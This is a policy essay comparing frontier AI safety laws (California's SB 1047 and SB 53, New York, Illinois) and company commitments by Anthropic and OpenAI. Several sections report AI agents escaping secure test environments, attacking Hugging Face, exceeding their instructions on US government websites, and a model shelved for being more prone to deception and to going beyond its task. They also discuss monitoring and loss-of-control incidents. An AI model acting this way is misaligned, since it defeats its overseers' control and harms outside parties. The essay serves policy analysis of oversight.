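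Supporters of process-based rules do not have to wait for catastrophes to see whether the rules work, because smaller failures are much more frequent. The National Academies suggest that regulators work with industry to track near misses and other events that tend to come before major accidents. Suppose that ten developers report 40 serious near misses, such as models breaking out of their test environments, over two years and only 20 over the next two. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop. A regulator could therefore learn something from four years of reports that it could not learn from 400 years of catastrophe records, because catastrophes are so rare.

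But near misses could mislead a regulator. The National Academies warn that they may not track the risk of a major accident closely enough to serve as legally binding targets. Developers could halve the number of times models escape from test environments without reducing the danger that someone uses a model to design a pathogen. A target would also discourage reporting, because managers whose company was fined for every near miss would soon classify many incidents as something else. Near misses are more useful as information than as targets, with penalties only for concealing them.

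Regulators can also look for leading indicators, measurements that may worsen before an accident does any damage. Examples might include how many days a worrying test result takes to reach someone who can delay a launch, and how many launches went ahead with safety checks unfinished. These resemble the visible signs of safety culture that the IAEA's advisers proposed for nuclear plants in 1991. They are harder to fake than a written policy because they record what people did when the schedule was tight.

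Audits would be needed to confirm the numbers. An auditor who only reads a company's policies can be deceived in the way Krawiec described. It would be better to rerun some of the tests, trace a sample of internal reports and interview engineers without their managers present. With the agreement of one or two senior people, an auditor might also plant a false alarm in a set of test results and see whether it reached the people deciding on the launch. This would test the company's habits directly, without waiting for a real emergency.

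Regulators can write specific rules now for hazards that people already understand. The National Academies observe that governments usually combine management requirements with specific rules for individual sources of risk, and Schuett and colleagues expect the same mixture in AI. The European code already combines an open-ended measure on risk culture with fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Specific rules can also make broad ones easier to enforce. If a company missed three deadlines in a year, for instance, a regulator would have good reason to look more closely at how it manages risk.

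These methods can show whether a company does what it promised and whether its smaller failures are becoming less common. If the audits are funded, they are a good answer to the charge that process-based rules are only paperwork. But they cannot show that the risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. For that, a regulator still has to rely on an argument about how the model could cause harm and why the safeguards would stop it. A safety case at least requires the developer to make that argument.

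### The knowledge gap in 2026

In their proposal, Schuett and colleagues described the danger of AI systems evading human control as fairly speculative. A November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes concerns that were once hypothetical as serious and documented. In that report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) cites models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. In 2024, the drafters of a rule on how developers must isolate a model during testing would have had to guess. Today they could start by asking what would have prevented this summer's break-in at Hugging Face.

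Governments have also built up some expertise. Britain set up a government institute to test advanced models in 2023, and the United States and Japan had similar bodies by mid-2024. The 2024 proposal assumed that regulators had, or would soon have, some of the skill needed to judge companies' work. But Ziosi and colleagues still say that companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise and that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) also warns that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing systems.

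Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. Three cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a government that trains experts in AI oversight has to compete for them with the companies it oversees.

On balance, the gap seems to have narrowed on what can go wrong, particularly in cybersecurity, but probably much less on whether a given safeguard will hold on the next model. This supports moving some duties from principles to rules now, starting with those where incidents have shown a specific failure, and leaving the rest as broad principles.

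Ziosi and colleagues describe the timing problem as an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. They propose using early laws to produce the missing evidence. Under California's SB 53, for instance, companies design their own risk management but must disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies can check their claims.

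This adds to the 2024 argument. A process-based rule can be worth having even if nobody can show that it lowers the risk, because it may give legislators the information they need to write a better rule later. In its first years, when counting catastrophes would be useless, such a rule could be judged by whether regulators have learned anything that would let them replace a broad duty with a specific one. By this measure, the law has failed if three years of disclosures have produced only well-written frameworks, even if no catastrophe has occurred.

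The dilemma does not settle what to do while the evidence comes in. Failing to prevent a catastrophe is the worse mistake, because it cannot be undone, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad rule. That favours some temporary hard limits, although rules can stay in force after they stop being useful, and a worthless compulsory test could make people feel safer than they are.

Schuett and colleagues expect the rules to become more specific as best practices emerge and regulators gain capacity, but they set no date for this. Companies strongly influence when best practices emerge, and legislatures decide whether to fund regulators, so either could delay the change indefinitely. One remedy would be a deadline in the original law, by which the regulator must either replace each broad duty with specific rules or explain publicly why it still can't.

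## California's move from a duty of care to published safety plans

California's legislature has passed two frontier AI bills by State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047, passed in August 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

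Reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, is the care that a sensible person would take in the same position. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied this standard before anyone had been hurt. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training a model, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The company would have decided whether to release the model without needing a licence or official approval, and the attorney general could have sued if he thought the decision careless.

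In such a suit, the court would have considered how good the company's protocol was, whether the company had followed it and how it compared with those of similar developers, so a thin protocol would have counted against the company. SB 53 has no equivalent test. In the text published by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the language of the old duty appears only in a preamble, where the legislature says that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" but imposes no duty on them.

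| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 training operations |
| Companies covered | Any developer of such a model | Main duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Write, publish and follow a safety framework |
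| Detail required in the plan | Enough for a third party to check compliance readily | A description of the company's approach to ten topics |
| Shutdown | Ability to halt training and every copy the developer controls | None |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents |
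| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent for later violations, if there is harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
| Other remedies for unsafe conduct | Court orders, damages and punitive damages | None in the act |
| New public body | Board of Frontier Models | None; the state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports |

Suppose again that a safety team gets odd test results a week before a launch. Under SB 1047, the company would have had to decide whether launching posed an unreasonable risk, and the attorney general could have asked a judge to stop the launch if he had learned of the results in time. Under SB 53, whether the company can launch depends on its own framework. If the framework says that staff must explain every anomalous result before release, launching with the results unexplained breaks the law. If it says only that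 managers will take test results into account, they can read the team's report and launch anyway.

SB 1047 would also have protected the engineer who found the results if she told the attorney general about an unreasonable risk, even if her employer had broken no law. SB 53's special protection is narrower. It requires her to reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" or that the company has violated the act. Results she cannot yet explain may not meet that standard. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees who qualify.

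Other employees in California can still report lawbreaking under an older statute, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies. A company that violates its own published framework is breaking the law, so a detailed framework gives these employees more to report than a vague one.

SB 53 requires some practices that the European code lists only as examples of a healthy risk culture. A large developer must give its risk staff an anonymous reporting channel, send whoever uses it a monthly update on the investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that retaliation probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

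### The veto and "trust but verify"

In his veto message, Newsom argued that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology industry association CCIA, says he was concerned that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk.

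Newsom's objection to SB 1047 about size also applies to SB 53, which he later signed. SB 53 keeps the same compute threshold and limits its main duties to companies with large revenues, so it also does not cover a small company with a dangerous specialised model. The legislature conceded in the preamble that such models might need another law. The bills differ much more in what they require of large developers, who do not have to satisfy a court that they took reasonable care under SB 53, as they would have under SB 1047.

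After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to design a new approach (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Their report recommended "trust but verify", meaning that companies manage their own risks and outsiders can check how they do it. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced that he had rewritten SB 53 on this basis (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

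The final law, SB 53, relies more on companies' own statements than on outside verification. In July 2025 the bill still required annual independent audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the Assembly committee's analysis at the time, but the legislature later dropped them. A developer now has to describe its approach to using outside assessors and state how far they were involved in each release. For five years, it must also keep the unredacted version of anything it publishes. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the unredacted protocol on request. SB 53 has no such rule, though he can still issue a subpoena during an investigation.

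Supporters saw the change as a workable compromise. The California Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), said the law would protect the public while helping innovation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while a less enthusiastic OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom in a letter of 11 August to align California's rules with the European code and avoid duplicate requirements. Critics thought the state had given up too much. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the state had traded away safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying.

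Both accounts seem partly right. SB 53 was the first American state law to turn voluntary promises about frontier AI into legal duties. But SB 1047 would have done this too, by requiring developers to implement their protocols as written, and it would also have required the protocols to be good enough.

### From a company's promise to a penalty

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes an alleged breach that shows how SB 53 works. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. OpenAI promised in the framework to assess each new model for four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each model would get a tier from one to three for each risk, with specific safeguards for each tier. SB 53 allows tiers but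 does not require them.

SB 53 required OpenAI to follow the framework once it had published it. It also requires a large developer to publish, with each new model, a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, found no tiers in the safety documents for any of the three releases.

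The Midas Project cannot sue for the penalty; only the attorney general can. He could argue that OpenAI broke its framework if it never assigned the tiers, or that it left required results out of its release documents if it assigned them privately. OpenAI says that it is "confident" it complied and that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. This defence is reasonable for cyber risk, since OpenAI used the older framework to rate Astra "critical", the highest level. It is much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess.

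If the attorney general won, a judge would set the fine for each violation according to its severity, up to $1 million. The law does not specify how to count violations. Three releases could count as three violations, with a maximum fine of $3 million, or as twelve violations, with a maximum of $12 million, if each missing tier counts separately.

OpenAI is exposed to this charge because it made a specific promise. If it had promised only to consider loss-of-control risks where appropriate, the attorney general would have had to prove that OpenAI did not consider them, or that considering them was appropriate when OpenAI thought otherwise. Because vague promises are hard to break, SB 53 gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to remove numbers, dates and firm commitments from the framework.

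An earlier dispute concerned similar wording. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and that OpenAI denied it. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as "high", which under the Preparedness Framework should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two outside analysts thought the wording was clear, but no independent body could settle the question before the release.

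Google's framework is similarly open to dispute. In it, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", but gives no figure for what counts as material. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1, an increase that looks material. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first said that the existing ones applied, and later that it had carried out additional ones.

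SB 1047 addressed vagueness by requiring a developer's protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 has no such clause. This omission may matter more than the loss of the shutdown requirement, because the rest of SB 53 depends on developers making enforceable promises.

Companies can also split their promises between two documents. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, even though it already had a much more detailed voluntary policy. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so California cannot enforce Anthropic's more demanding promises. Gallagher's organisation campaigns for stricter rules, but the incentive she describes, to keep demanding promises out of the enforceable document, follows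 from the law itself.

A company can change a specific promise in its framework without permission, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore weaken a requirement, release a model the next day and explain the change three weeks later. Trying to hide the change would be risky, because the documents published at launch must summarise the steps taken under the framework, and the law forbids materially misleading statements about compliance. A company willing to defend the change in public could probably do this lawfully.

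The attorney general has some grounds for challenging a vague framework. Courts must interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, and the law penalises a company that fails to publish a "compliant document". He could argue that a framework does not comply if it is so vague that nobody can tell how the company approaches the ten topics. That argument might work against an empty framework, but it would be much harder to make against forty pages of sensible prose with no firm commitments.

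Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has said the lack of prescription is arguably a strength because the technology is changing so fast. But SB 1047 would have required companies to write checkable promises without telling them what to promise, and California could do the same.

### What the largest fine costs

Gallagher put Anthropic's annualised revenue at nearly $20 billion in early 2026. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.005 percent of that, or about 26 minutes of revenue. The same share of a $60,000 annual income is $3. Twelve maximum fines would equal just over five hours of the company's revenue.

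A company deciding whether to delay a launch would probably compare the fine with the cost of waiting. If a new model would raise annual revenue of $20 billion by a tenth, a week's delay would cost about $38 million in sales. The company might recover some of those sales later, but dozens of maximum fines could still cost it less than the delay.

| Law | Largest fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue |
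|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| SB 1047, model with $100 million of training compute | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
| SB 1047, model with $1 billion of training compute | $100 million, then $300 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | $600 million |

The figures for SB 1047 somewhat overstate its strength, because its fines would have applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer could not have been fined merely for failing to publish its protocol, as it can be under SB 53. Breaking SB 53 could also put off customers if a court ruled that a company had ignored its own safety promises. Still, the fine alone is unlikely to deter a large developer from a valuable launch.

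### Where New York and Illinois go further

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the original bill differed markedly from California's law on definitions, obligations and penalties, and the amendment, signed in March 2026, brought the two into line. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) consider this convergence more important than the remaining differences.

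Some of those differences could still help a regulator. New York will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, as SB 1047 would have done, and to write more detailed frameworks than California demands, according to Kodama and Chen. Its law also sets a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations and creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. An official who reads every framework each year should find it easier to recognise a vague one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

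Illinois requires the independent audits that California dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the act, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Cooley (2026) says the auditor must have suitable expertise and no specified conflicts of interest, and must identify material departures from the law's requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to a state agency and the attorney general. The framework and audit duties do not begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

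An auditor could have found out whether OpenAI had assigned its missing tiers without waiting for a watchdog to read its safety documents. But the audits check companies against their own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. A company with an undemanding framework could pass every year. Gallagher makes the same objection about Anthropic's compliance framework. She thinks an auditor would probably approve it because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow. Illinois's audits therefore address false claims of compliance more than weak promises. Combining them with SB 1047's rule on checkable wording would address both.

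Enforcement still depends on public officials in all three states. Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts, while California lets covered employees sue over retaliation. Congress could still override the three laws. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

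### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and has so far led to several allegations but no publicly known fine. Its most serious test was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the attack and that Wiener called this a mistake.

The gap comes from the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from an actual catastrophe. Under these categories, if a thief copied a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report it. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens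 outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could argue that its agents broke through the controls without deceiving anyone.

SB 1047's definition was broader. It included theft of a model's weights, autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and the critical failure of technical controls, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would have been much more likely to meet that definition, in which case OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it.

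After the attack, OpenAI requested that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the original law, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. This is some evidence that legislators can learn from a weak law what a stronger one needs, although the lesson here came from an incident that nobody had to report under SB 53.

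California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th, while monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he alleges about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. He also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

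The larger number does not prove that OpenAI broke SB 53. Many of the incidents may have fallen outside the law's narrow definition, and the law keeps incident reports confidential. But if the allegation is accurate, outsiders relying on OpenAI's public disclosures would have missed about two-thirds of the known incidents.

Bonta based the suit on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Neither Xinhua's report nor *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions a claim under SB 53. The older laws carry a much smaller fine than SB 53, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but they let Bonta ask a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it surrender profits, neither of which SB 53 allows.

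Bonta's central complaint, that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, is close to what SB 1047's duty of care would have covered. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that every major developer faces the same problem, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. If Bonta wins, California will have enforced something like a duty of care without passing one, but only after an attack and with more legal uncertainty than under a statute written for AI.

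In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a critical first step that should not be the last. They say that California still needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and that in carrying out the law it must decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. They are sympathetic to "trust but verify", and one of the report's contributors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had helped lead the expert group that proposed the policy.

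Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly makes itself more capable. Much of that could happen inside a company before it releases anything. SB 53's public reports are due only when a developer makes a new model available to others. For models used internally, a large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risk assessments every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" it chooses by notifying the office in writing.

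## Restraint chosen by the companies: Anthropic's scaling policy and OpenAI's pause

SB 53 requires a large developer to keep the promises in its safety framework, but the developer decides what to promise and can later promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their first frameworks in 2023, before any American state could enforce them. In 2026 both companies reached the point where restraint would slow them down in a race with their rivals.

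### How Anthropic's policy worked in 2023

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea it borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its own models were then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks did, or if it could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4 but promised to do so before training a level 3 model.

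Each level required safeguards against both theft of the model's weights and misuse by customers. At level 3, for instance, Anthropic could not release a model if expert testers found that it still posed a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. To detect when a model was nearing the next level, the company would test it each time "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and every three months in any case. It would design the tests to give a warning before the model reached that level, leaving some time to finish the safeguards.

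Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if the safeguards still weren't ready, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. People who wanted to train the next model therefore had a reason to help the security team.

The policy also led Anthropic to apply the stricter safeguards once it could no longer rule out that a model needed them. A company that acts only on proof of danger will probably launch a model despite odd results on a test about biological weapons. Anthropic followed its rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards without having established that the model had reached level 3. The promise affected a product, although the safeguards were ready in time and the company did not have to pause.

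But Anthropic chose the thresholds and judged whether its own safeguards were good enough. Its board could also rewrite the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. Outsiders who thought Anthropic had broken its promise could complain publicly, but the policy gave them no right to make the company stop.

### From a promise to stop to a promise to explain

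Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy by July 2026, five of them since February, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The early revisions kept the pledge to pause but changed other parts of the policy. In October 2024 the company extended the testing interval from three months to six to give staff time to test properly. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the weights from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that standard.

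Anthropic may have had good reasons for the May change, since a determined employee with access to the weights is very hard to stop. But Anthropic was acting as its own regulator. If a government regulator relaxed a standard a week before the first company had to meet it, people would want to know whether the company had asked for the change.

Anthropic dropped the pledge itself on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a "binary trigger": if AI reached a certain threshold, Anthropic would stop training unless it could be certain of safety. The company replaced this with more flexible responses. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It now publishes recommendations for the whole industry,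 a roadmap for its own safety work, and risk reports with provisions for external review. Outsiders got more information but lost a clear standard for judging a decision wrong, an exchange similar to the one California made when it passed SB 53 after the veto of SB 1047.

One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reports. A board member preferred the flexible approach to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In Homer, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast because he knows that he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them. Critics could use the same image against Anthropic, because a company that expects commercial pressure most needs binding commitments when that pressure arrives, and Anthropic dropped its own before they had ever made it pause.

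People disagree about how firm the pledge was. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, argued over an earlier piece's description of such commitments, in which a company would delay development "if needed" until its safeguards were in place. One thought it would be "kinda weird" to read into this an unstated exception for cases where rivals did not delay, but conceded that the piece discussed escape clauses and said change was expected to come mainly through government policy.

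Anthropic's policy had escape clauses. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. It later added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The commitment it abandoned in February was therefore already conditional. But the clauses make the change harder to justify, because the company could have kept the general rule and publicly invoked the exception if a reckless rival made it necessary.

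### The six-week delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September 2026 calling for a slowdown in AI development. In a second essay, on 30 November, he revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

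Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Anthropic is also holding back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new model for research into more capable ones.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI may develop, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both assessments can be right, because six weeks is a lot for one company to give up, but when dangerous capabilities arrive also depends on the research that Anthropic is continuing and on rivals that have not stopped.

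The forecasters' figure also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If its engineers fix a security gap that would have let a thief copy the next model, the delay will have been worth far more than three days. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether the gap has been fixed, because Anthropic sets the higher standard and decides when it has met it.

By a rough calculation, Anthropic went far beyond what the law could have made it do. If annual revenue is $20 billion and a new model adds a tenth to that, as assumed earlier in weighing California's fines, releasing the model six weeks late would cost about $230 million in sales, or 230 times the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53. The true cost may be lower if Anthropic makes up some of the time later, but managers who cared only about penalties would not have chosen the delay.

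Twelve days before Amodei's announcement, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision to drop the pledge. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signers included safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they probably agreed on little except that Anthropic was being inconsistent.

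Anthropic gave up something valuable by choosing to delay, which rebuts part of that charge but not the complaint about the pledge. The company can end the present delay whenever it likes. Under the 2023 policy, a pause would have lasted until the safeguards were ready, and Anthropic would have had to amend a public document to end it sooner.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is similar to Anthropic's original policy. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability, OpenAI cannot deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

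Two events tested the framework in the summer of 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. Astra had played no part in the July attack. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company told Axios the framework required it to slow down.

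The Astra decision is good evidence that a written threshold can change behaviour. OpenAI acted the day after its staff concluded that they could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Nobody outside the company could have known if it had. The company was following a rule it first published in 2023, when no model came close to the threshold.

OpenAI went further on 18 August, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while staff did smaller experiments. The company had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored work. If staff receive the most serious kind of alert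 and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. In a good safety culture, a team with odd test results would be expected to do much the same, but OpenAI has put the expectation into a procedure with a deadline.

Even the dates of the pause are hard to establish from outside the company. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, but ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the same day that the company "would" pause, and the Associated Press later placed the first halt in July. No independent body was responsible for confirming when training stopped or what continued.

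Despite the improvements, OpenAI's agents again escaped a secure test environment in September, and the company paused training a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The incidents did not appear to expose any nonpublic information. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again.

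On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The release had been due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond its task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI fitted GPT-4o's safety tests into a single week, having already planned a celebration for the launch.

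By 23 October, four weeks after the second pause, OpenAI had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

| Announced or begun in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Did its framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped some uses of frontier models in research | Apparently not |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter security | Yes |
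| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week training pause and kept its largest run on hold | Partly, because of Astra |
| Late September | Paused training of its latest models | Apparently not |
| 28 September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Apparently not |

The last column is partly inferred. The framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, such as carrying out a cyberattack, so a tendency to deceive does not cross one by itself. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the framework. If the "bar" that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet was internal, OpenAI could lower it for the next model without anyone noticing.

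OpenAI chose these measures itself. California and Florida have sued the company, but neither California nor the European Commission has yet penalised it over the incidents. The White House accord of September carries no legal penalty. When reporters asked President Trump about AI that month, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reports.

### Promises a company cannot keep alone

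Anthropic's best defence of its February decision is that a flexible promise can be more honest than a strict one. A pledge to stop misleads everyone who relies on it if the company knows it would not stop while its rivals carried on. Legislators who believe that the leading developers will halt at a dangerous threshold have less reason to pass a law requiring it. A lone pause could even increase the danger if the most careful company stopped and a careless one took the lead. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

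Later events have weakened this argument. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News. Anthropic then delayed its own training run although its rivals had not agreed to wait. Companies can evidently slow down alone for a few weeks, but they probably cannot stop alone for a year, and the old pledge had no time limit.

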